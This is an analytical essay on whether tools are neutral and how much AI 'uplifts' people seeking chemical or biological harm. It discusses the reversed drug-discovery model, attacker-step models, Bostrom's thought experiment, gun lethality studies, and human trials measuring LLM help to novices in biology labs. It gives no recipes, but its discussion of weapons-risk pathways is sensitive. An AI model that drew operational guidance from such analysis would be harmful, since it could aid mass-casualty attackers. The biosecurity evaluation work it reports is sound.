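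In less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, the program generated 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and many new substances, some of which it predicted to be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina, who led the published account, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before". Urbina and the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, were uneasy about the results and decided not to narrow them down further, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules.

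The experiment is good evidence for one condition of the argument's first step, that an optimizer is as usable for harmful targets as for harmless ones. The software already had to predict toxicity to search for medicines, and its predictions were just as useful for finding toxic molecules as for avoiding them. A company could not remove that ability without making the program worse at finding safe drugs.

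The experiment is much weaker evidence that the software reduces the skill a user needs. The users were experts working with their own company's program, and they knew how to change its target and interpret its output. They saved time, but the experiment included no beginners and did not test what the same experts could have done by other means.

The output is also less impressive when compared with the baseline. The known weapons on the list suggest that the program was searching in the right region, but finding them again gives no uplift, because anyone could already have learned of them. The new molecules might give some uplift if they work. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist quoted in The Japan Times (2022), was not sure that anyone needs a new compound "in order to wreak havoc", since existing ones are terrible enough. The newspaper added that computers could not yet predict how new molecules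 would behave inside a human body, and that finding out still took trial and error.

Lowe argues, in effect, that design was never the stage holding people back. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, similarly told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory has repeatedly proved impossible in practice. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher then at Johns Hopkins, thought that producing so many candidates so easily could still speed up the making of weapons. These views are compatible, because a tool can save months of design work for a state programme with its own chemists and laboratories without helping a person who has neither.

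The physical stages may not be a fixed obstacle, however. The researchers warned that many companies offer to synthesize chemicals for customers and that this business is poorly regulated. If so, some users could pay for skills they lack, and the protection would depend on how carefully the companies check their orders.

### Helping novices and helping experts

Some tools let novices do what experts can already do, and others let experts do what nobody could do before. Sandbrink applied this distinction to AI and biology in 2023. He argued that language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, would mainly lower barriers by making existing knowledge available to more people. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help design proteins and other biological agents, would mainly raise the "ceiling", meaning the worst harm the most capable groups could cause.

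In the search example, suppose an expert's knowledge rules out all but 2¹⁵ of the 2³⁰ designs, which is 15 bits. With 1,000 tests, the expert has about a 3% chance of finding the one that works. An assistant that only passes on what experts know gives the novice the same 3% chance and doesn't help the expert. A design tool with 20 bits raises the expert's chance to about 98%, but if only experts can operate it, the novice gains nothing. If the assistant can also operate the tool for the novice, both reach 98%.

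| Tools available | Novice's chance | Expert's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | one in a million | 3% |
| Assistant with expert knowledge | 3% | 3% |
| Design tool that only experts can operate | one in a million | 98% |
| Assistant that operates the design tool | 98% | 98% |

Sandbrink foresaw the last row too, writing that the convergence of the two kinds of AI could raise the ceiling and make it broadly accessible. He acknowledged that this was speculation at the time. Both language models and design tools have improved greatly since. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

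The distinction is still in use. At a January 2026 expert meeting summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants emphasized that language models lower the barriers for a wide range of users, and others that design tools may raise the ceiling for sophisticated ones. But the two have become less separate. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* judged that scientific novices were unlikely to use the design tools successfully, because they would need both scientific knowledge and programming skills. It expected, however, that general-purpose AI could overcome this by taking requests in plain language, choosing a tool, running it and explaining the results.

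By June 2026 there was some evidence for the first part of that forecast. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents, which are language models that can use other software to carry out tasks. The agents could manage initial interactions with biological tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. An agent that can choose a tool and run it may still be unable to design something that works, and the researchers recommended testing design abilities separately.

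An agent, like a person, can have access to a tool and still use it badly. *AI for Biologists* (2026) explains that a common standard for connecting agents to software appeared in late 2024 and let any compatible agent call a biological model. Developers then found that agents also needed written instructions, called skill files, on matters such as when not to trust a tool's output. In these files, experts write down part of the judgement that Agrawal and colleagues assign to the human user, so that an agent can apply it for someone else.

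*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, stresses that AI can lower barriers without advancing biology, simply by reducing the expertise people need to use what already exists. The Forum also thinks that agents may help with the practical work of a harmful project by coordinating tasks and changing plans as circumstances change. They would then be helping beyond the design stage, with work that a design optimizer doesn't do.

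It is still unclear which group gains more in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make experts more efficient or enable novices. It adds that evaluations generally test one tool at a time, although a real project might involve several, so they could underestimate or overestimate the risk. In the table above, testing the assistant and the design tool separately would never show a novice doing better than 3%.

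### Equal bits and unequal danger

A tool's danger does not rise in step with its bits of optimization power, so ranking tools by bits would not show how far each has moved from neutrality. The number of bits depends partly on choices that don't affect what the tool can do, including the choice of which outcomes to count. Suppose someone adds a thousand absurd recipes, such as mixtures of sand and water, for every recipe in the glue program's list. The program still finds the same ten glues, but it now has about 10 more bits because those glues make up a smaller share of the list. Its users gain nothing, since none of them would have tried the absurd recipes.

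The ranking matters just as much. It shows which outcomes are better than others, but not by how much. If one program finds the best of a million glues and another finds the deadliest of a million poisons, both have about 20 bits of optimization power. The drug-discovery software is an even closer comparison, because the program was the same before and after the reversal. If it was equally selective in both directions, its optimization power did not change, yet one list could help patients and the other could help kill people.

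*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that accounts for how good the outcomes are, but doesn't find a satisfactory one. Adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can reduce one candidate almost to zero. Another candidate changes with the scale used to score outcomes, much as the number in a price changes when it is in cents instead of dollars.

Readers of these posts also objected that the measure ignores how an outcome came about. One reader imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and another that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization, though both are equally easy to press. Another reader pointed out that if time and resources don't count, the best method is usually to try everything. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used, and he accepts that exact measurement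 is impossible outside small, formal problems.

The button objection has a practical counterpart. A handbook that prints the one working design out of 2³⁰ gives its reader all 30 bits, even though it does no searching. A strong optimizer that finds the same design gives the user the same help, so optimization power is at most one source of uplift. It becomes the more important source when nobody has found the design yet, or when each user needs a different one.

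A better measure for this purpose would start from what the user could do without the tool. The 2023 post allows for this because it counts bits relative to a default, which can be what would happen if the person did nothing or took some standard action. If the default is the user's baseline, the design tool in the table adds 20 bits for a novice who can operate it, 5 bits for the expert and none for someone with the handbook.

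Even this corrected measure does not track danger. In the three-stage project, a perfect design tool gives between 6 and 7 bits to both the beginner and the person who is good at building and using the device. With the tool, the beginner has a 0.01% chance of success and the other person has an 81% chance.

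## How cheaper means turn intentions into harm

A tool that makes a harmful act easier can lead to more harm even if nobody's wishes change. Some people who already wanted to commit the act become able to, and others who had decided it wasn't worth the trouble now decide that it is. How much harm increases depends on what else was stopping these people, and on whether the tool also helps those who want to stop them.

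### Lower costs and the same wishes

Morrow uses a simple economic model to argue that bad effects don't require vicious or ignorant users. In the model, an invention lowers the cost of reaching some goal, where cost includes time, effort and discomfort as well as money. A cancer drug that works in fewer sessions lowers the cost of treatment even if its price stays the same, and the internet has lowered the emotional cost of saying hurtful things to strangers. If a goal was out of reach before, its old cost counts as infinite.

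In Morrow's example, Iris loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. She prefers Broadway shows to those at her local theatre, but not enough to travel six hours for one. Then a high-speed train cuts the journey to an hour each way. Suppose a Broadway show is worth 10 to her, a local one is worth 5, and each hour of travel takes away 1. Before the train, a trip to Broadway was worth 10 − 6 = 4, so she went to the local theatre. With the train it is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so she goes to New York. Any explanation of her new habit has to mention the train, even though it didn't change her tastes or force her to do anything.

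Iris has nothing to feel guilty about, but Morrow suggests extending the model to people with mixed motives. Conscience then becomes a penalty that applies only to unethical acts. A person does wrong when

*benefit − practical cost − penalty from conscience > value of behaving well*

Suppose a clerk could gain 100 by forging invoices. The work and risk subtract 60, the clerk's conscience subtracts another 50, and staying honest is worth 0. Forgery comes to −10, so the clerk stays honest. A program that produces convincing invoices then cuts the work and risk to 30. The total rises to 20, and the clerk commits the fraud. A colleague whose conscience subtracts 80 stays honest either way. Among people with the same opportunity, the program changes the behaviour of those whose conscience subtracts between 40 and 70.

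A defender of neutrality could answer that the clerk was greedy all along. The IEET essay on Morrow's argument raises a related worry that even ordinary motives deserve some blame when people know what their actions add up to, as when a fisherman knowingly contributes to overfishing. But both points are about blame, and neither changes the forecast that fraud will increase. Anyone making that forecast needs to know about both the clerks and the program.

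### Willing people and able people

Suppose that 1,000 people in a country are willing to carry out a certain kind of attack, and that one person in 10,000 is able to. If willing people are as likely as anyone else to be able, the expected number who are both is 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.1, so there is about a 10% chance that the country contains anyone who is both. If a tool then makes one person in 100 able, the expected number rises to 10, and there is almost certainly at least one, even though the number of willing people hasn't changed.

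As with the safe-opening device described earlier, the expected number is a product, so a hundredfold cut in either the willing share or the able share would bring it back from 10 to 0.1. Someone who points to the 1,000 willing people as the sole source of the danger has picked out one factor and ignored another on which the result depends just as much. (How to divide the credit between the two is a separate problem.)

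The calculation assumes that ability and willingness are unrelated, which may be wrong in either direction. Suppose the 10,000 people who were able before the tool arrived were specialists, and only a tenth as likely as other people to be willing. The expected number of people both able and willing was then 0.01. The tool adds 990,000 people with ordinary levels of willingness, which raises the expected number to about 10. The danger grows by a factor of about a thousand, rather than a hundred, because the skill barrier had kept the ability among people unlikely to misuse it.

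Biology may be one such case. In the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy lists an inherited cultural prohibition and the need for laboratory skill among the obstacles to turning biology into a weapon. People have historically learned that skill through something like an apprenticeship. If they absorb the prohibition along with the skill, a tool that replaced the apprenticeship would provide the skill alone.

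People who want to do harm may seek the skills they need, and people who could succeed may be more tempted to try. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that an individual or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. It assumes that experts are more likely to try, with about 0.3 per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology trying in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 per million of everyone else.

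Righetti then considers future AI systems that could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. Without further safeguards, the estimated number of people able to engineer a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of such an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1%, because most of the newly able people come from groups that Righetti considers less inclined to try. Righetti also assumes that the AI's help doubles the rate at which people in those groups try, as Morrow's model would lead one to expect. Without that assumption, the chance of an epidemic would rise even less.

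These figures are very uncertain judgements. The 90% range for the yearly chance is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI coach and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject-matter experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the estimates, and their own medians were similar, at 0.1% and 0.6%.

### Long chains and hard steps

Someone who wants to cause harm and gains one new ability may still fail at another step. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a series of steps, all of which an attacker must complete. A few attackers, such as governments, are powerful and a great many are weak, and more powerful attackers have a better chance of completing each step. The model implies that an attack, if it happened, would probably come from one of the powerful attackers, even though there are far fewer of them. As the number of steps falls, weak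 attackers quickly become the more likely source.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 weak groups each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, 10 powerful groups each have a 90% chance, and all of them try.

| Steps needed | Expected successes, weak groups | Expected successes, powerful groups |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

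Removing steps barely affects the powerful groups, which would probably have completed them anyway. For the weak groups, each step removed multiplies the expected successes by ten. A tool that does one step for a weak group therefore adds little danger if the chain has six steps, but a great deal if it has three. So the same help can matter more after other tools and services have shortened the chain.

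The table treats all steps as equally hard. Sandberg and Nelson find that when they aren't, the hardest step is the main limit on attackers. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step, finding out whether a new organism will spread outside the laboratory, is so hard that it determines who can cause a global biological catastrophe. Spread depends mostly on the environment the organism enters, so nobody could predict it from the design alone, not even a superintelligent AI, which would lack the data. It would have to be tested in realistic conditions, which is slow and expensive, and Montague thinks only well-resourced groups that intend harm could do this.

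If Montague is right, better design tools would do little to widen the group of people who could cause the worst outcomes. The argument is weaker on how much harder this step is than the others. Montague says tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times, and a range that wide suggests a rough guess. The argument also concerns new organisms with global consequences, so it doesn't rule out smaller attacks that don't require this step.

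### Easy nuclear weapons

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a thought experiment in which nearly all the hard steps in building a nuclear weapon disappear at once. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

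Szilard could try to keep the discovery secret, but other scientists would eventually make it too. Governments could ban glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and fragments of glass would remain everywhere. Bostrom expects that people would destroy many cities, out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen. The people in this imagined history are no worse than those in the real one, and their world is far more dangerous only because bombs are easy to make.

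The danger depends on how many people with a motive for mass destruction can act on it and how much damage each could do. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. But if the same five people could make a disease in that year that would kill billions, civilization would probably last only a few years. An invention can thus be extremely dangerous if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. Bostrom leaves open whether any technology that destructive and easy to use remains to be discovered.

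Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with such motives would reduce this kind of risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. It would halve the number of attackers if nothing else changed, but the risk falls by less because it depends on whether there are enough attackers to devastate civilization, and nobody knows in advance how many that would take. It might take a single attacker with one technology and several hundred with another.

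Suppose the number of attackers needed to cause a disaster is uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, so it is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the group of attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between half the group's size and its full size. That interval spans a factor of two, which is about a tenth of the logarithmic range, so halving the group has about a one in ten chance of preventing disaster.

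By the same reasoning, halving the number of able people would help just as little. But a new tool can make a hundred times as many people able within a few years, while Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature could reduce the number of people with destructive motives nearly enough. A partial exception is a new technology that only specialists in certain laboratories can use. Employers could screen this small group, which might reduce the risk considerably until the technology became easier to use.

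### Guns, knives and calibres

Real cases are harder to interpret than thought experiments, because determined people may find a substitute for the tool. In a 1958 book on homicide in Philadelphia, the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang argued that taking away the gun would prevent few killings, because the offender would choose another weapon. If he was right, a gun provides little uplift over the baseline of other weapons. Experts still disagree. In a RAND survey, experts who favoured permissive gun laws gave a median estimate that 90% of the gun homicides a policy prevented would happen by other means, while those who favoured restrictive laws gave a median of 20%.

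The legal scholar Franklin Zimring replied to Wolfgang ten years later in *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* Wolfgang's argument assumes that the offender has a fixed aim, but Zimring suspected that many killers do not. In Chicago in 1967, 82% of homicides grew out of altercations, such as fights over money or drink. Most victims of fatal shootings there had only one wound, though most guns hold several bullets. A bar fight tends to stop when one person is too badly hurt to go on, and whether that person dies may depend on which weapon was within reach.

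From 1965 to 1967, Chicago police recorded 16,518 knife attacks, of which 2.4% (391) were fatal, and 6,360 gun attacks, of which 12.2% (777) were fatal. National figures follow the same pattern. According to *Firearms and Violence*, American offenders used guns in 28% of serious violent crimes but in 71.5% of homicides.

Zimring tested whether guns kill more often than knives because people who mean to kill choose guns. He looked at where attackers had wounded their victims during four weeks in late 1967. About 70% of knife attacks caused wounds to areas such as the head, chest or abdomen, compared with 56% of gun attacks, so knife attackers did not seem less serious. He also deliberately tilted a comparison against his own view by counting every gun attack as serious but only those knife attacks that left deep wounds in vital areas. Gun attacks were still fatal two and a half times as often.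 Zimring declined to predict how many lives a ban would save, and wrote that the data supported nothing more precise than "quite substantial".

Comparing guns with other guns removes some of the remaining doubt about intent. Zimring (1972), in *The Medium Is the Message*, found that victims were more likely to die when the gun had a larger calibre (roughly the width of its bullet). Fatal and non-fatal shootings were otherwise much alike. Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, repeated the analysis with better data, using police files on criminal shootings in Boston from 2010 to 2014. They studied 220 people who died and a random sample of 291 who survived, and knew the calibre in 367 of these cases.

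Criminals do not get their guns at random, so Braga and Cook first looked for other differences that might explain the deaths. They found no significant relationship between calibre and the number of shots, the number or location of wounds, the victim's characteristics or the circumstances of the attack. They would expect the same result if the guns had been randomly assigned.

Braga and Cook then compared the odds of death, meaning the number of victims who died divided by the number who survived. After adjusting for the victim's characteristics, the neighbourhood and whether the shooting was indoors, they found that the odds were 2.3 times as high with a medium-calibre gun, such as a 9 mm, as with a small-calibre one, such as a .22, and 4.5 times as high with a large-calibre gun, such as a .45. They calculated that if all the guns had been small-calibre and nothing else had changed, there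 would have been 39.5% fewer gun homicides.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 95% confidence interval for large calibres runs from 2.4 to 8.7, and the unadjusted counts give ratios of only about 1.5 for medium calibres and 3 for large ones. The data come from one city, and the police often did not know the calibre, especially when the victim survived. Shooters with larger guns might also have been more determined or more skilled in ways not evident from the wounds.

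The gun lobby objects instead that the study tested calibre alone and ignored the cartridge and the bullet's weight and design (NRA-ILA, 2019). Calibre is indeed a crude measure of a gun's power, but these other features also belong to the weapon. If they affect who dies, that is further evidence against the view that only the shooter's intent matters.

All of this evidence concerns what happens after an attack has begun. Zimring noted that no statistics showed how many attacks would not have happened without a gun, so the studies leave out any effect that easier means have on the decision to attack. They are also weaker evidence about planned crimes. Zimring accepted that a gangland assassin who could not get a gun would turn to something like dynamite. Someone who spends months planning an attack with a design tool is more like the assassin than the drinker in a bar fight, and would look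 for a substitute. Wolfgang's argument is stronger in such cases, if a good substitute exists. An assassin has several, but a person who needs a design that only an expert or a powerful optimizer could produce may have none.

### What defenders gain

Cheaper means also help defenders. The IEET essay points out that technology lowers the cost of monitoring, which makes it easier to enforce agreements that people would otherwise be tempted to break, such as limits on fishing. Montague likewise argues that the advances in biology that help an attacker in the early stages of making a biological weapon also help defenders in the later ones. If smallpox returned, doctors would already have vaccines, treatments and tests, and officials would know from the first diagnosis that they were facing an emergency.

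A further factor in the product can represent the defence:

*expected successes = population × willing share × able share × share who get past the defences*

In the country of 100 million, suppose that defences stop half of all capable attackers. The tool then raises the expected number of successful attacks from 0.05 to 5. Defences would have to stop 99.5% of attackers to bring it back to 0.05. The tool might make that possible, because only about 10 of the million people now able to attack are willing to, and the rest include everyone who might work on defence. But their numbers help little if most of them have no reason to use the tool, or if a single successful attack does damage that nobody can undo.

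In software, attackers and defenders can use the same tool to search for security flaws. Suppose a program contains 20 flaws and the tool can find 18 of them. If the program's maker uses the tool first and every user installs the repaired version, an attacker with the same tool finds nothing to exploit. If the attacker uses it first, or if users put off the update, the attacker has up to 18 ways in. The tool is equally powerful in both cases, so the advantage depends on who searches first and how quickly repairs reach users. If a stronger tool could find the last two flaws, attackers and defenders would again be competing to find them first.

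Software favours the defence in one respect, because a fix costs almost nothing to copy. A vaccine must be produced, delivered and given to each person. Even if a tool speeds up the design of pathogens and vaccines equally, the defence could still fall behind because of these physical steps. Some weapons may have no adequate defence, and Bostrom suggests that nuclear weapons could be one example.

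Bostrom recommends trying to speed up protective technologies and slow down the dangerous ones they protect against, so that the defences arrive first. Even if every possible technology will eventually be invented, a defence that comes first can prevent a period in which attackers have the advantage. This doesn't solve the problem when attack remains easier than defence even after both technologies are fully developed.

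Defenders may also benefit unevenly. Morrow discusses a mechanical tomato harvester that only large farms could use profitably. It lowered their costs, which lowered the market price, so small farmers had to pick more tomatoes to earn the same income. Similarly, a large company with its own security staff might use a flaw-finding tool to repair its systems, while a small company without such staff would have the same defences against better-equipped attackers.

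How easy a tool is to use can decide which side it helps. Morrow imagines a website with information about political candidates. If the site is hard to use, it will benefit well-funded interest groups but not ordinary voters. A simpler version would help the voters. For the same reason, making a tool easier to use can favour the defence when the attackers are already experts and the people who need protection are not.

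## What trials with human participants have found

Most of the figures given so far for how much a tool helps its user were invented examples, but trials with human participants provide some real ones. In computer-based tests, untrained people answered hard biology questions much better with AI models than with the internet alone. In the largest laboratory trial, however, people with models were no more likely to finish the work than people without them.

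### What the developers have promised to measure

AI developers have committed to watching for uplift without specifying how large it must be. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of these commitments. OpenAI has promised to track whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond the baseline, to novices who want to create biological threats. Anthropic has promised to identify whether its models "significantly help" individuals to deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

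The standard trial follows from that wording. It is the randomized comparison from the introduction, run with people who lack the relevant training. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. The graders do not know who was in which group. Random assignment spreads differences in talent and determination across the groups, so if one group does much better, the models are the likely reason.

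Vaccaro and colleagues want a third condition in which the model does the task alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a participant worked well with the model or just copied its answer.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy task, either harmless work that needs similar skills or a written plan that nobody carries out. Success at a proxy may be a poor predictor of success at making a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on one safe task predict results on other, similar tasks before using that task to predict results on a dangerous one.

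A trial also needs a number to stand for "meaningful" or "significantly". Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio:

*uplift ratio = performance with the model ÷ performance without it*

They suggest that trials should be large enough to detect the smallest ratio that would be a safety concern, and give 5 as an example. Researchers at Amazon chose a different rule. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) count uplift as "material" only if it is statistically significant and amounts to at least 10% of the scale on which experts grade the work. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

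These two standards can give different results. If 5% of people succeed without a model and 17% with one, the ratio is 3.4, which is below 5, but the increase of 12 percentage points is above Amazon's minimum. If the success rates are 0.1% and 1%, the ratio is 10, but the increase is only 0.9 points. A developer could therefore report either result as meaningful or negligible, depending on which standard it had adopted.

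### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of hands-on work in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. (An LLM is a large language model.) The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Each had a set of goals, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included unneeded items, but no instructions for reaching the goals.

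Three core tasks represented the work of building a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a low-risk virus that cannot replicate by itself. Seventy-seven people could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous exchanges.

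Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people (6.6%) in the control group. Two more successes among the model users would have reversed the order. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for the separate tasks, which include a warm-up and an extra task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
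| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants, though the difference in growing cells came close. People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed the step. The models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further into them, though few people in either group finished.

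The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. For the three core tasks together, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. A second analysis pooled all the tasks and put the ratio for a typical task at about 1.4, with the same upper limit. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis only after low completion rates weakened the main one, so it deserves less weight. Still, both analyses make a fivefold uplift very unlikely.

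Neither rules out a doubling. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them.

The pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, was far smaller. Its ten participants, employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory, had to make harmless bacteria produce a certain protein. Five of them could use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had succeeded. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

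*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that such trials cannot rely on tests of statistical significance because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. It recommends recording in detail where participants succeed and fail. In an early test, for example, a version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that did not have one. Such observations can explain why a model fails to help. But a developer deciding whether help is "meaningful" also needs to estimate how large the effect is, and ten people are too few for that.

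### The same generation of models at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that required only a computer. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Participants with AI could switch between several models of the same generation as those used in Active Site's laboratory, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

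Models raised the share of questions novices answered correctly from about 5% to about 17%, so novices with models still got roughly five out of six wrong. The headline result that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate uses an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer in the two groups. The effect is still large, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) leaves little doubt that it is real.

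Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four task sets, and novices with models outscored the experts on three of them. On a virology troubleshooting test, for instance, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts scored 22%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so the comparison does not show how well experts could do with the same models.

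The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. This is striking evidence for the second step of the uplift argument, which holds that a stronger optimizer reduces the skill a user needs. On many of these questions, the novices needed so little skill that they would have done better to submit the model's answer unchanged.

One long design task showed no uplift, with average scores of 0.58 for the control group and 0.53 for people with models. Everyone who attempted it had received the research paper that explained the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues think that this removed most of the models' advantage, much as a cheap handbook would remove the glue program's. (Part of the instructions was also missing, and some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.)

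The trial has other weaknesses. Ten participants switched between working with and without models in a fixed rather than random order, and a few people found some of the questions posted online. Neither problem seems large enough to account for the whole effect.

### Why the two results differ

The laboratory result surprised people who study these risks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict it. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Forecasters with strong general track records came closest, but they also expected the models to help.

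Part of the explanation is that hands-on stages are hard to help with in words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Scoring also matters, because a computer test gives credit for each correct answer even if the next one is wrong, whereas a single failed task in the laboratory kept a participant out of the final count.

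The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, reanalysed the laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts. They looked at whether participants chose the right components and method for the DNA task, a step that could be done entirely at the computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested a mixture of right and wrong components and, according to their notebooks, went on to use wrong ones. Only 29 used the right components with the right method, and 12 of those completed the task.

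About 41% of the people who began the hands-on work with a sound plan finished it. If all 60 had started with a sound plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Even so, a lack of manual skill cannot fully explain the weak result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

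A novice may also be unable to get good advice from a model that could give it. Experts write most test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a model could have commented on a photograph of their cells. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Between the second week and the eighth, the model users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

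The British government has made a stronger claim than Active Site's results support. Its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credits AI systems with helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been out of their reach. Hong and colleagues' results fit that claim for individual steps, but their trial found no such effect for a whole project with the models of mid-2025.

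### Written plans in four domains

Amazon's trial was larger and covered more kinds of weapon, but its participants only wrote plans. Gupta and colleagues had usable data from 527 participants, who had at most some undergraduate training in the relevant science. Each received a fictional attacker's profile and a limited budget. One group used a pre-release AI model from the start, and a second used ordinary internet search. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This tested whether the model helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one. At least four specialists graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

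Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in only one of the four domains, radiological. Yet in every domain, the specialists had rated some of the model-assisted work, from 19% to 69% of it, as equal to an expert's. A model can thus give expert-level instructions without giving material uplift, presumably because people can find much of the same information elsewhere. Evaluators who tested only the model's answers would have flagged a risk in all four domains.

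A finding of "no material uplift" can still include some uplift, because Amazon counts an improvement as material only if it appears in both new plans and revised ones. The researchers also used a stricter threshold for statistical significance to account for the number of comparisons they were making. In the chemical domain, the model helped people revise the practical side of their plans, but the result did not meet the full standard.

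Vaccaro and colleagues argue against this kind of strictness because a false alarm may delay a product, while a missed danger could lead to deaths. They say researchers should also report the results before any such correction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends much stronger evidence than usual before researchers claim a new effect. That makes sense for a scientific journal, where a false discovery can mislead other researchers for years. A developer deciding whether to release a model has more reason to follow Vaccaro and colleagues, because it would otherwise treat a failure to prove danger as proof of safety.

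After the trial, Amazon trained the model to correct the problems it had found and updated its filters. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The trial therefore measured uplift from a version that Amazon did not release. A more serious limitation is that nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are specialists' estimates of what would happen. Like the virologists who tried to forecast Active Site's results, these specialists may overestimate how much a good plan helps a beginner.

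### Trials in cybersecurity

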